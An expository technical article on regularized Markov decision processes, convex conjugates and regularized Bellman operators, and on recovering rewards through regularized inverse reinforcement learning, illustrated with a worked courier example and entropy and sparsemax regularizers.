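# Regularized Markov decision processes and recovering a reward from a regularized policy

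## Sequential decisions, policy regularizers and the inverse problem

A regularized Markov decision process models an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent receives a reward minus a penalty that depends on how it spreads its probability over the available actions. The model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by pursuing reward. Researchers in that field had used particular penalties for years, analysing each separately, before *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) put them into one framework. A regularized process has exactly one optimal policy, whereas an ordinary one can have many. This makes the framework useful for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the search for a reward under which some observed behaviour is optimal.

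### The decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. In state s the agent takes an action a, receives the reward r(s,a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. The discounted sum of rewards is called the return. Discounting keeps the return finite over infinitely many steps, so a reward of c at every step adds up to c/(1−γ). A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state, and the ordinary problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

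A courier leaves a depot by one of three roads. Road A gives a reward of 1 and ends the trip. Road B gives 0.35 and leads to a second stop, where the courier has only one available action, which gives 0.5 and ends the trip. Road C gives 0.1 and ends the trip. All rewards are zero after the trip ends. With γ = 0.9, road B is worth 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from s onwards under the policy π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes a first and follows π afterwards:

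Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V^π(s′)]

The action values at the depot are therefore (1, 0.8, 0.1), and a courier who picks the roads with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has an expected return of 0.76.

One more object describes where a policy spends its time. The visitation distribution is the normalized discounted frequency with which π visits each state-action pair:

d_π(s,a) = (1−γ) E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ]

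The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the courier is in s and takes a at step t, and 0 otherwise. For the courier just described, the three roads out of the depot get weights of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The second stop gets 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027, and the finished trip, a state the courier never leaves, gets the remaining 0.873. The average reward under these weights is 0.076, and dividing it by 1−γ gives the expected return of 0.76.

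### A penalty on the policy

A regularized MDP changes only the objective. The agent now maximizes

J_Ω(r, π) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) − Ω(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

where Ω, the policy regularizer, is a strongly convex function of the action probabilities in a state. Its argument is the whole list of probabilities, not the action that the agent happens to draw. The commonest choice is negative Shannon entropy, Ω(p) = λ Σₐ p(a) ln p(a), with a positive weight λ that goes by the name of temperature. Entropy is zero for an agent that always does the same thing and reaches its maximum, ln n, for one that picks uniformly among n actions. Subtracting negative entropy thus amounts to a bonus for randomness.

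For the courier, who has a real choice only at the depot, the arithmetic is short:

| Policy at the depot | Expected value | Entropy | Objective, λ = 1 | Objective, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always road A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.76 | 1.030 | 1.790 | 0.863 |
| Uniform | 0.633 | 1.099 | 1.732 | 0.743 |

At the higher temperature, the mixed policy does better than the other two. At the lower one, the courier does better to stick to road A. Geist and colleagues say that choosing this weight well is important in practice and that the right choice depends on the problem. If the weight is too high, the solution has little to do with the original task, and if it is too low, the penalty has almost no effect. Some algorithms therefore vary it during training, much like a learning rate.

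People accept a penalty that pulls the agent away from the best action partly because it can help exploration and stability. An entropy bonus keeps the policy from becoming deterministic too soon, so the learner continues to find out about other actions. For stability, Trust Region Policy Optimization, a widely used training algorithm, limits how far each new policy may move from the previous one, as measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two distributions differ. The evidence for the stability benefit is mostly empirical. Geist and colleagues analyzed how errors accumulate in a general planning scheme with a fixed regularizer and got the same bound as without one, "no better nor worse". They suspect that the more random policies help, but they leave the proof to future work.

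In the inverse problem, regularization serves a different purpose, which is to account for people choosing imperfectly. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the entropy bonus as a way to treat a demonstrator's poorer actions as random mistakes. Every action then has positive probability, so no set of demonstrations is impossible under the model.

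### Why strong convexity gives a single optimum

The courier's possible policies at the depot form a triangle, the probability simplex. Each corner represents always taking one road, each edge represents mixing two, and the centre represents the uniform policy. The expected action value forms a plane above the triangle, with heights 1, 0.8 and 0.1 over the corners. Such a plane always reaches its maximum at a corner. If two corners tie for the highest value, every policy on the edge between them is optimal, and if all three tie, every policy is optimal.

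The graph of Ω is a bowl over the same triangle. Strong convexity means that the bowl curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount. Formally, there is some m > 0 such that, for any two distributions p and q, the value of Ω at their midpoint is below the average of Ω(p) and Ω(q) by at least (m/8)‖p − q‖². Subtracting the bowl from the sheet leaves a dome with only one highest point, because if there were two, the point halfway between them would be higher than either. The height of the dome at its highest point, as a function of the action values, is the convex conjugate of Ω.

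This argument covers a single state with fixed action values. Geist and colleagues extend it to the whole process, where action values depend on later choices. They prove that exactly one policy attains the best regularized value in every state.

### The inverse problem without a regularizer

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem for MDPs in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They had two uses in mind, learning a skill from a demonstrator and finding out what reward a natural system optimizes. Write π_E for the policy to explain, usually called the expert's, and J(r, π) for the expected return without any penalty. The task is then to find

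argmax over r of { J(r, π_E) − max_π J(r, π) }

The bracket measures how far the expert's return under r falls short of the best possible return. It is never positive, and it is zero exactly when the expert is optimal.

A reward can make the bracket zero without explaining the expert's behavior. Under a constant reward c, every policy earns c/(1−γ), so every policy is optimal and the bracket is zero whatever the expert did. The usual example is a reward of zero everywhere, which fits a careful driver and a drunk driver equally well. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) calls such rewards degenerate solutions.

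Recovering a reward is even harder when the expert mixes her actions. Suppose the courier splits her trips among the three roads in proportions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). In an ordinary MDP, this is optimal only if the roads have exactly equal value, since otherwise she would gain by dropping the worse ones. No reward can therefore explain both why she uses all three roads and why she favors A.

### What the regularizer changes

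When the entropy penalty is restored with λ = 1, a constant reward no longer makes every policy optimal. The reward contributes the same c/(1−γ) to every policy, so the agent maximizes only entropy, which is highest for the uniform policy. In a talk on their paper, Jeon, Su and colleagues (2021) try constant rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on and get the uniform policy each time. The courier's mix has an entropy of 1.030, which is 0.069 below the maximum of 1.099, so it is suboptimal under any constant reward, and no constant reward can explain her behavior. Constant rewards remain correct answers for an expert whose policy is uniform. With another regularizer, a constant reward makes the distribution with the smallest Ω optimal.

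Although each reward now has a unique optimal policy, different rewards can still share the same one. If the courier is paid 1 extra on every road, the dome over the triangle rises by 1 but its top doesn't move sideways, so her best policy stays the same. It also stays the same if she is paid the full 0.8 when she sets out on road B and nothing at the second stop, because the action values at the depot are still (1, 0.8, 0.1). This second change is an example of potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps without altering the optimal policy. Geist and colleagues point out that shaping works in regularized MDPs just as it does in ordinary ones. So when they argue that the inverse problem is no longer ill-posed, they mean that each reward now determines a single policy. Observers still can't identify the agent's true reward from its policy alone.

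The penalty does remove one old ambiguity, the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward doesn't change the optimal policies of an ordinary MDP, but in a regularized MDP it has the same effect on the policy as halving the temperature, so the courier would favour road A more strongly. However, behaviour determines the reward's scale only relative to λ, which the observer has to assume.

### From maximum entropy to any regularizer

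Before the general theory was developed, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used entropy to choose among explanations in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the reward was linear in known features of the path, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns, with unknown weights θ. They required the model to match the demonstrators' average feature counts. Many distributions over paths do this, and they chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the counts. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

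The maximum-entropy model differs from adding noise to each choice separately. For example, a driver may have three equally good routes, two of which share their first road and fork later. If the driver chooses with equal probability at each junction, the separate route has probability one half and the other two have one quarter each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route probability one third, because the later choice makes the shared road more attractive.

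Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles of driving on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the rest from their origins and destinations. The predicted route matched at least 90% of the real one's distance in 53.0% of test trips, compared with 50.4% for a model with noise at each choice and 43.1% for taking the fastest route. The improvement over the noisy-choice model is modest but statistically significant.

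Maximizing the entropy of whole paths suits road networks because each turn has a predictable result. When outcomes are random, path entropy also includes the randomness of the environment, and maximizing it biases the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky results, as Gleave and Toyer show. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) replaced it with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of each action given what the agent knows at that moment. The discounted form is H(π) = E_π[ −Σₜ γᵗ ln π(aₜ|sₜ) ], which is the bonus that negative Shannon entropy adds to the regularized objective at λ = 1. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to agents in very large populations.

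A reward enters this scheme through the matching constraint. To maximize H(π) while matching the expert's expected features, attach a multiplier θ to each feature and form the Lagrangian

H(π) + θ·( E_π[features] − E_expert[features] )

Here the expectations are of discounted feature totals. The multipliers act as the weights of a reward r = θ·features, so the Lagrangian is the agent's return plus its entropy, minus the expert's return. The dual problem maximizes this over π and then minimizes it over r. Now flip the sign, add the expert's own entropy, which does not depend on r, and allow any table of rewards in place of a linear one. The result is the maximum-entropy IRL objective:

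argmax over r of { J_{−H}(r, π_E) − max_π J_{−H}(r, π) }

The subscript −H means that the regularizer is negative Shannon entropy. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon used the same max-min structure, written with costs instead of rewards, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016).

Nothing in the final expression depends on the regularizer being entropy. Jeon and colleagues put any strongly convex Ω in its place:

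IRL_Ω(π_E) = argmax over r of { J_Ω(r, π_E) − max_π J_Ω(r, π) }

The bracket is again the expert's shortfall, but now only one policy makes it zero for a given r. A reward therefore solves the problem when its optimal policy matches the expert's in every state the expert reaches.

Searching for such a reward by trial takes a lot of computation, because evaluating the inner maximum means solving a full reinforcement learning problem for every candidate r. The search would be unnecessary if the reward could be computed directly from the policy π and the regularizer Ω.

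## Convex conjugates and the regularized Bellman operators

Recovering a reward from a policy requires knowing which policy each reward produces. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin first find this policy for a single state with given action values, using the convex conjugate, a standard transformation from convex analysis. They then pass the result back from state to state, much as in ordinary dynamic programming.

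### The convex conjugate

Let q be the list of action values in one state, and let ⟨p, q⟩ = Σₐ p(a) q(a) be the expected action value under a distribution p. The convex conjugate of Ω, or Legendre-Fenchel transform, is

Ω*(q) = max over p of { ⟨p, q⟩ − Ω(p) }

where p ranges over the probability simplex. This is the height of the dome at its top. With negative Shannon entropy it has the closed form λ ln Σₐ exp(q(a)/λ). For the courier's action values (1, 0.8, 0.1), that comes to 1.800 at λ = 1 and 1.013 at λ = 0.1. Her mix (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) scored 1.790 at the higher temperature, so it is close to the best she can do there.

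The gradient of Ω* is the optimal policy itself. To see why, let p_q be the unique maximizer for q, and change the action values by a small amount h. An agent that sticks to p_q gets ⟨p_q, q + h⟩ − Ω(p_q), and the best policy does at least as well, so

Ω*(q + h) ≥ Ω*(q) + ⟨p_q, h⟩

The right-hand side is a plane with slope p_q that touches the graph of Ω* at q and never rises above it. At a kink, several such planes would touch the graph, each with a different maximizer as its slope. The maximizer is unique, so there is no kink, and ∇Ω*(q) = p_q. For the courier at λ = 1, raising the value of road A from 1 to 1.01 raises Ω* by 0.0045, because under her best policy, (0.449, 0.368, 0.183), she takes that road 45% of the time.

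Three further properties follow from the definition. If Ω(p) lies between L and U for every p, then

max q − U ≤ Ω*(q) ≤ max q − L

The lower bound holds because the agent can always take the best action, with a penalty of at most U. The upper bound holds because no policy has an expected action value above max q or a penalty below L. For Shannon entropy over n actions, L = −λ ln n and U = 0, so Ω* exceeds the largest action value by at most λ ln n. Adding a constant c to every action value raises Ω* by c without changing the best policy. Ω* is also monotone, because if no action value falls, no policy's objective falls, and so neither does the maximum.

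Ω* is a smooth approximation of the maximum. Without a regularizer, a courier who prefers road A switches entirely to road B as soon as B becomes slightly better. With a regularizer, her choice probabilities shift gradually as the roads' values change. *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention* (2017) relates the speed of this shift to the curvature of Ω, with twice the curvature halving the largest possible rate of change. For Shannon entropy, if no action value moves by more than ε, the absolute changes in the probabilities add up to at most ε/λ.

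The technique comes from optimization. Many functions that people want to minimize are maxima of simpler functions, and their kinks slow down gradient methods. Nesterov (2005), in *Smooth minimization of non-smooth functions*, smoothed the maximum by adding a weighted term to the expression being maximized, which cut the number of steps needed for accuracy ε from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. The smoothed function differs from the original by at most the weight times the largest value of the added term, as Nesterov (2012) shows in *Looking into the Black Box. Structural Optimization*. Regularizing a decision problem involves the same trade-off between smoothness and accuracy.

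### The Fenchel-Young inequality and the Bregman divergence

Because Ω*(q) is a maximum, every distribution p satisfies

⟨p, q⟩ ≤ Ω(p) + Ω*(q)

This is the Fenchel-Young inequality. It becomes an equality exactly when p is the best policy for q, that is, when p = ∇Ω*(q).

The equality can also be used to recover action values from a policy. Suppose that Ω is differentiable and that p gives every action positive probability. At the optimum, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another, so q(a) minus the partial derivative of Ω with respect to p(a) is the same for all actions. Hence q = ∇Ω(p) + c for some constant c. An observer who knows Ω and sees the policy can therefore work out the action values up to one constant per state.

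When p is not optimal, the gap between the two sides measures how much the agent loses by using it. This gap is closely related to the Bregman divergence,

D_Ω(p‖p′) = Ω(p) − Ω(p′) − ⟨∇Ω(p′), p − p′⟩

This divergence is the height of the bowl-shaped graph of Ω at p above its tangent plane at p′. It is never negative and is zero only when p = p′. Swapping p and p′ generally changes its value, so it isn't a distance in the usual sense. For negative Shannon entropy, it equals λ times the KL divergence, λ Σₐ p(a) ln(p(a)/p′(a)).

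If the best policy p_q gives every action positive probability, then q = ∇Ω(p_q) + c for some constant c. When we substitute this into the Fenchel-Young gap, the constant cancels and the gap equals D_Ω(p‖p_q). At λ = 1, the courier's mix falls 0.010 short of the best possible objective, and the KL divergence of her mix from the best policy is also 0.010.

### Two Bellman operators

To extend this to a whole process, start from any guess v at the state values. The guess implies the action values q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)]. The regularized Bellman operator for a policy π is the usual one-step update minus the penalty:

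[T_π,Ω v](s) = ⟨π(·|s), q(s,·)⟩ − Ω(π(·|s))

Choosing the best distribution in each state gives the optimality operator:

[T_*,Ω v](s) = Ω*(q(s,·))

The distribution that attains this maximum, ∇Ω*(q(s,·)), is the greedy policy for v.

Suppose the courier begins with v = 0 everywhere and λ = 1. The first update sets the value of the second stop to 0.5 and the value of the depot to Ω*(1, 0.35, 0.1) = 1.657, because it counts only the immediate reward of road B. The second update includes the value of the second stop, which raises the depot's value to 1.800. A third update changes nothing, because no trip has more than two steps. In a process that can go on forever, the values approach their limit but may never reach it.

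They do approach a limit because both operators are γ-contractions: each update shrinks the largest difference between two value functions by at least the factor γ. For the optimality operator, take value functions v₁ and v₂ that differ by at most δ in any state, and a state s where the update of v₁ is the larger. Let π₁ be the greedy policy for v₁. It may not be the best policy for v₂, so using it there can only lower the result. Therefore

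[T_*,Ω v₁](s) − [T_*,Ω v₂](s) ≤ [T_π₁,Ω v₁](s) − [T_π₁,Ω v₂](s) = γ E[v₁(s′) − v₂(s′)] ≤ γδ

The rewards and penalties cancel in the middle step because both terms use the same policy. In states where the update of v₂ is larger, the same argument applies with v₁ and v₂ swapped. The rate does not depend on the size or shape of Ω.

A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting point. The fixed point of T_π,Ω is the regularized value of π. The optimality operator T_*,Ω has fixed point v_*,Ω, whose greedy policy is π_*,Ω. Applying that policy's operator to v_*,Ω returns v_*,Ω, so v_*,Ω is the regularized value of π_*,Ω. No other policy has a higher regularized value in any state, because T_*,Ω v is at least T_π,Ω v for any π and v. Since both operators are monotone, this inequality still holds after any number of updates and in the limit.

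A regularized MDP has only one optimal policy, π_*,Ω. Any policy whose value is also v_*,Ω must attain the maximum of ⟨p, q⟩ − Ω(p) in every state, and because Ω is strongly convex, only one distribution does so in each state.

Geist and colleagues took the idea of a smoothed maximum inside a recursion from *Differentiable Dynamic Programming for Structured Prediction and Attention* (Mensch and Blondel, 2018). Mensch and Blondel worked with paths through finite graphs without cycles, for tasks such as labelling the words of a sentence or aligning two time series. They wanted the result to be differentiable so that a neural network could be trained through it.

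They also compared smoothing at each junction with smoothing once over all complete paths. Among regularizers that sum the same function of each probability, only negative entropy gives the same value both ways. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, the fork adds ln 2 to the shared road's value at λ = 1, so a driver who decides junction by junction takes that road with probability two thirds. With another regularizer, the choices at junctions, which the theory of regularized MDPs describes, need not match a regularized choice among whole routes.

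### What the penalty costs in the original problem

The optimal policy of a regularized MDP usually isn't optimal for the reward alone. Let v_* be the best ordinary value and v^π_*,Ω the ordinary value of the regularized optimal policy, with no penalty subtracted. Geist and colleagues prove that in every state

v_* − (U − L)/(1−γ) ≤ v^π_*,Ω ≤ v_*

The upper bound is immediate. For the lower bound, the discounted penalties of any policy sum to between L/(1−γ) and U/(1−γ). A policy that is optimal without the penalty therefore has a regularized value of at least v_* − U/(1−γ), and the regularized optimal policy's regularized value is at least as high. Adding back the regularized optimal policy's penalties, which total at least L/(1−γ), gives the lower bound.

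With four actions and Shannon entropy, U − L = λ ln 4. At γ = 0.9, the loss is therefore at most 13.9 for λ = 1 and 1.39 for λ = 0.1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 10, so the bound for λ = 1 is uninformative, while the bound for λ = 0.1 guarantees that the policy's return is within 1.39 of the best. The number of actions matters much less than the temperature, since increasing it to a thousand at λ = 1 raises the bound only to 69.1.

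Actual losses can be far smaller than the bound. With three roads, the bound is 11.0 at λ = 1 and 1.10 at λ = 0.1, but the courier's regularized optimal policies lose only 0.238 and 0.024. The gap is large because the bound covers the worst case at every step forever, and the courier has only one real choice to make.

### Iterating with a fixed regularizer

To compute the optimal policy, Geist and colleagues adapt modified policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between improving a policy and evaluating it. Round k + 1 consists of

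π_{k+1} = the greedy policy for v_k
v_{k+1} = (T_π_{k+1},Ω)^m v_k

The scheme applies m evaluation updates to each new policy. With m = 1, it is regularized value iteration, v_{k+1} = T_*,Ω v_k. As m goes to infinity, it becomes regularized policy iteration, which evaluates each policy fully before improving it.

Two widely used deep reinforcement learning methods fit this scheme with negative entropy and m = 1. Soft Q-learning trains a network to predict action values, using r + γΩ*(q(s′,·)) as the target for each observed transition. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) trains a separate network to imitate the greedy policy. Geist and colleagues consider SAC closer to value iteration, although its inventors presented it as policy iteration.

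Without approximation errors, the scheme converges geometrically. After K rounds, the policy's regularized value differs from the optimum by at most 2γ^K/(1−γ) times the initial error. At γ = 0.9, every 22 rounds cut this bound by a factor of ten. The scheme converges to the optimum of the regularized problem, so running it longer does not remove the loss from regularization in the original problem.

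### Penalizing change instead

An algorithm can avoid that permanent loss by penalizing change. Instead of subtracting a fixed Ω, it subtracts the Bregman divergence from the previous policy:

π_{k+1} = argmax over π of { ⟨q_k, π⟩ − D_Ω(π‖π_k) }

Penalizing each new policy's divergence from the previous one has the form of mirror descent, an optimization method in which each step balances improving the objective against divergence from the current point. The penalty shrinks as successive policies become more alike, so it need not keep the policy from reaching the optimum of the unregularized problem.

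With KL divergence, each round multiplies the old probabilities by exp(q/λ) and rescales them to sum to one. Suppose the courier starts from the uniform policy with λ = 1 and already knows the action values. Her probability of taking road A is 0.449 after one round, 0.545 after two, and 0.881 after ten, and it approaches one with more rounds. Ten rounds at λ = 1 give the same policy as a fixed entropy penalty at λ = 0.1.

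Geist and colleagues analyse two versions, which differ only in how they evaluate a new policy. The first keeps the divergence from the previous policy as a penalty during evaluation. The second uses the new policy's divergence from itself, which is zero, so it evaluates the policy by its ordinary reward. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) is the second version with KL divergence and full evaluation, except that it constrains the divergence instead of penalizing it.

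For both versions, the analysis bounds the regret, the sum over all rounds of each policy's shortfall from the original optimum. Let π_* be an optimal policy of the original problem. With exact computations, the new policy's shortfall against π_* in one update is at most

D_Ω(π_*‖π_k) − D_Ω(π_*‖π_{k+1})

A round can therefore fall short of π_* only if it also brings the policy closer to π_*. When these differences are added up over all rounds, everything cancels except the first and last terms, and the total is at most D_Ω(π_*‖π₀), however many rounds there are. After accounting for later steps and for errors in the initial values, the average regret over K rounds is at most

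(1−γ^K)/(1−γ)² × (2γ‖v_* − v₀‖ + R)/K

Here ‖v_* − v₀‖ is the largest initial error in any state, and R is the largest possible divergence from the starting policy. For KL divergence and a uniform starting policy, R is λ ln n. The average regret therefore falls in proportion to 1/K.

The mirror-descent bound falls much more slowly than the geometric bound for a fixed regularizer, mostly because the two bounds measure different things. With four actions, γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and an initial error of 10, the mirror-descent bound is about 1,939/K, so it takes roughly 1,939 rounds to reach 1, while the fixed-regularizer bound falls below 1 after 51. The mirror-descent bound applies to an average over all rounds, which includes the poor early policies. Geist and colleagues note that a regret bound for ordinary dynamic programming would be the same apart from R, which accounts for only 139 of the 1,939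 in this example. The two schemes also converge to different optima.

An average-regret bound guarantees that, for any given distribution of starting states, at least one policy so far has average regret no larger than the bound. The latest policy may still be bad, so Geist and colleagues suggest keeping the best one found. They also show that an algorithm can reach the original optimum by gradually lowering the weight of a fixed regularizer. The average regret falls like (ln K)/K if the weight falls like 1/k, and like 1/√K if the weight falls like 1/√k.

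*A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) had already linked several of these algorithms to mirror descent. It used the long-run average reward and penalized the joint distribution of states and actions instead of the policy in each state. TRPO's inventors had claimed only that each policy would be at least as good as the last. Neu and colleagues showed that TRPO with exact computations is identical to an older algorithm with a known regret guarantee, and so converges to the optimal policy. They found no such guarantee for A3C, a policy-gradient method with an entropy bonus, because its objective changes from one iteration to the next.

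They also compared the approaches in a small grid world with rewards of 5, 50 and 200, the largest being the hardest to reach. The agent had to learn the effects of its actions over 500 rounds of 500 samples each. Every method did poorly with very strong regularization and settled early on the middle reward with very weak regularization. At intermediate strengths, the mirror-descent methods sometimes found the path to the largest reward. Value iteration with a fixed temperature and a fixed uniform reference policy did not find it at any temperature tested. This fits the theory, but a single small environment can't show how the methods compare elsewhere.

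### Approximate values and hidden states

Later researchers used the two operators in other algorithms. *A Convergence Result for Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* (2019) applies them to methods that learn a policy and its value together. *Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) uses Ω* to pass values up a search tree and its gradient to choose which branches to explore. The problem is harder when the agent can't store a separate value for every state or can't observe the state.

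The contraction proof assumes that the algorithm can represent any value function. In large problems, the algorithm may use linear function approximation, which writes each action value as a weighted sum of a fixed set of features. After every update, it must then project the result back onto the functions those features can express. Xi, Garcia and Momčilović (2024), in *Regularized Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, point out that the update and the projection together need not be a contraction in any norm, so the values may diverge.

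The remedy is to keep two sets of weights. One set moves quickly to track the projected update, and the other follows the first in smaller steps. A smooth function also maps the next-state values into a bounded range. After T steps, the average gradient of the remaining error is of order T^(−1/4)(log T)^(1/2), so halving it takes about sixteen times as many steps, ignoring the logarithm.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the matrix converting the mismatch between the two sets of weights into a gradient never becomes singular. Otherwise the gradient could vanish while the mismatch remained. Even under this assumption, the bound on the policy's error includes a term for what the features can't express, which no amount of data removes. The bound is also inversely proportional to the temperature, because a lower temperature weakens the penalty and makes the policy more sensitive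 to errors in the action values.

Xi and colleagues tested the method on MountainCar, a control problem in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. They tried six feature counts, with 20 runs for each. One of their two temperature settings had the best average score in four of the six cases, and ordinary Q-learning and double Q-learning had the best average in one case each. The spread between runs was often as large as the differences between methods, so the results don't establish a clear advantage.

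When the agent sees only part of the state, it has to act on a summary of its past observations, such as the last few. The next summary may depend on more than the current one, so the Markov property can fail. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, prove that regularized Q-learning still converges with probability one. The proof requires a fixed exploration policy that keeps trying every action with every summary, and standard conditions on the learning rate.

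The limit is the fixed point of the optimality operator for an artificial regularized MDP whose states are the summaries. Its rewards and transitions are averages over the hidden states that occur with each summary during exploration. In a simulation with four hidden states and two possible observations, 25 runs of 100,000 updates each converged to the predicted values.

A different exploration policy changes those averages and hence the limit, so the agent isn't guaranteed to find the best policy based on its summaries. Regularization can help, because an agent that can't tell two states apart can sometimes do better by choosing at random. The regularized limit typically mixes actions, while ordinary Q-learning ends with a deterministic policy.

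## Common regularizers and the policies they produce

The same action values lead to different policies under different regularizers. Each policy solves the optimality condition from the previous section, which requires q(a) minus the partial derivative of Ω with respect to p(a) to be the same for every action the agent uses. The solution is a short formula for some regularizers, while others require a numerical search for one unknown number.

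### Shannon entropy and KL divergence

For negative Shannon entropy, Ω(p) = λ Σₐ p(a) ln p(a), the partial derivative is λ(ln p(a) + 1). So q(a) − λ ln p(a) must be constant across actions, which gives the softmax policy:

p(a) = exp(q(a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(q(b)/λ)

The conjugate, Ω*(q) = λ ln Σₐ exp(q(a)/λ), is called the log-sum-exp function. For the courier at λ = 1, these formulas give the earlier policy (0.449, 0.368, 0.183) and Ω* = 1.80. At λ = 0.1, she still takes road C about once in 9,200 trips.

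The softmax gives every action a positive probability, so it does badly when there are many poor actions. Suppose the depot had 97 more roads, each worth 0.1 like road C. At λ = 1, the courier would take A or B on only 4.4% of her trips.

The penalty can instead be the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy p_ref, Ω(p) = λ Σₐ p(a) ln(p(a)/p_ref(a)). Sinha and colleagues give the solution, which is a softmax weighted by the reference:

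p(a) = p_ref(a) exp(q(a)/λ) / Σ_b p_ref(b) exp(q(b)/λ)

Here Ω*(q) = λ ln Σₐ p_ref(a) exp(q(a)/λ). If the reference is the courier's old mix (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), her best policy at λ = 1 is (0.605, 0.297, 0.098) and Ω* is 0.81. A very high temperature keeps her at the old mix, whereas with Shannon entropy it would push her towards the uniform policy. With a uniform reference, the policy is the ordinary softmax and Ω* is lower by λ ln n than with Shannon entropy. Geist and colleagues identify this version of the smoothed maximum as the "mellowmax". An action that has zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability whatever its value, because any positive probability would make the penalty infinite.

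### Tsallis entropy and the sparsemax

The physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed a generalized entropy in 1988 that has an extra parameter, the entropic index. The corresponding regularizer is

Ω(p) = −λ · k/(q−1) · (1 − Σₐ p(a)^q)

where k is a positive scale factor and q is the index. The literature uses the same letter for action values, so the Tsallis formulas below write z(a) for the action value divided by λ. With k = 1, the regularizer approaches negative Shannon entropy as q approaches 1.

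Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, used the case q = 2 and k = 1/2, where Ω(p) = (λ/2)(Σₐ p(a)² − 1). Its partial derivative is λp(a), so an action's probability rises in a straight line with its value once that value passes a threshold τ:

p(a) = max(z(a) − τ, 0)

This is the sparsemax, which *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) introduced for classification and for attention in neural networks. It is the point of the probability simplex closest to z. To find the threshold τ, one sorts the values from largest to smallest and finds the largest m for which 1 plus m times the m-th value exceeds the sum of the first m values. The agent uses only the first m actions, and τ = (S − 1)/m, where S is the sum of their values.

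For the courier at λ = 1, the test succeeds for one road (2 > 1) and for two (2.6 > 1.8), but fails for three (1.3 < 1.9). The threshold is therefore (1.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4, and her policy is (0.6, 0.4, 0). The conjugate is

Ω* = λ ( ½ Σ (z(a)² − τ²) + ½ )

with the sum over the actions in use. It comes to 1.16 here. Adding 97 more roads worth 0.1 would change neither the policy nor Ω*.

The temperature λ controls how many roads she uses. Up to λ = 0.2, the gap between the best two roads, she always takes A, so her policy is still optimal in the original problem. Between 0.2 and 1.6 she uses A and B, and above 1.6 she uses all three. A softmax policy settles on a single action only in the limit of zero temperature.

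### When an action can have probability zero

A regularizer is steep if its gradient grows without bound as any action's probability goes to zero. Negative Shannon entropy is steep because its derivative, λ(ln p(a) + 1), falls to minus infinity. Negative Tsallis entropy with q = 2 has derivative λp(a), which only falls to zero, so it is not steep.

An optimal policy can leave out an action only if the regularizer is not steep. Suppose the agent never takes action a, and consider moving a little probability to it from an action b that the agent does use. Per unit of probability moved, the expected value changes by q(a) − q(b), which is finite. If the regularizer is steep, the penalty falls at a rate that grows without bound as the amount moved shrinks to zero. A small enough move therefore improves the regularized objective however low q(a) is, so the original policy wasn't optimal. If the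 derivative at zero is finite, the move doesn't improve the objective once q(a) is low enough, and the agent leaves a out.

If an expert never takes an available action, no finite reward explains their behaviour under a steep regularizer, but many do under the sparsemax. For example, the courier's policy is (0.6, 0.4, 0) whether road C is worth 0.4, 0.1 or far less, so an observer cannot recover road C's exact value from the policy.

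### Other values of the Tsallis index

*Tsallis Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extended the analysis to every positive index. An index below 1 gives a steep regularizer, while an index above 1 allows the policy to give some actions zero probability. With k fixed at 1, the entropy shrinks to zero as the index grows, and the policy becomes greedy.

The general theory assumes that the regularizer is strongly convex. With three or more actions and an index q above 2, Ω is strictly convex but not strongly convex, because its curvature in the direction of p(a), λkq·p(a)^(q−2), vanishes at zero probability. The optimal policy is still unique, but it is no longer guaranteed to change at a limited rate with the action values.

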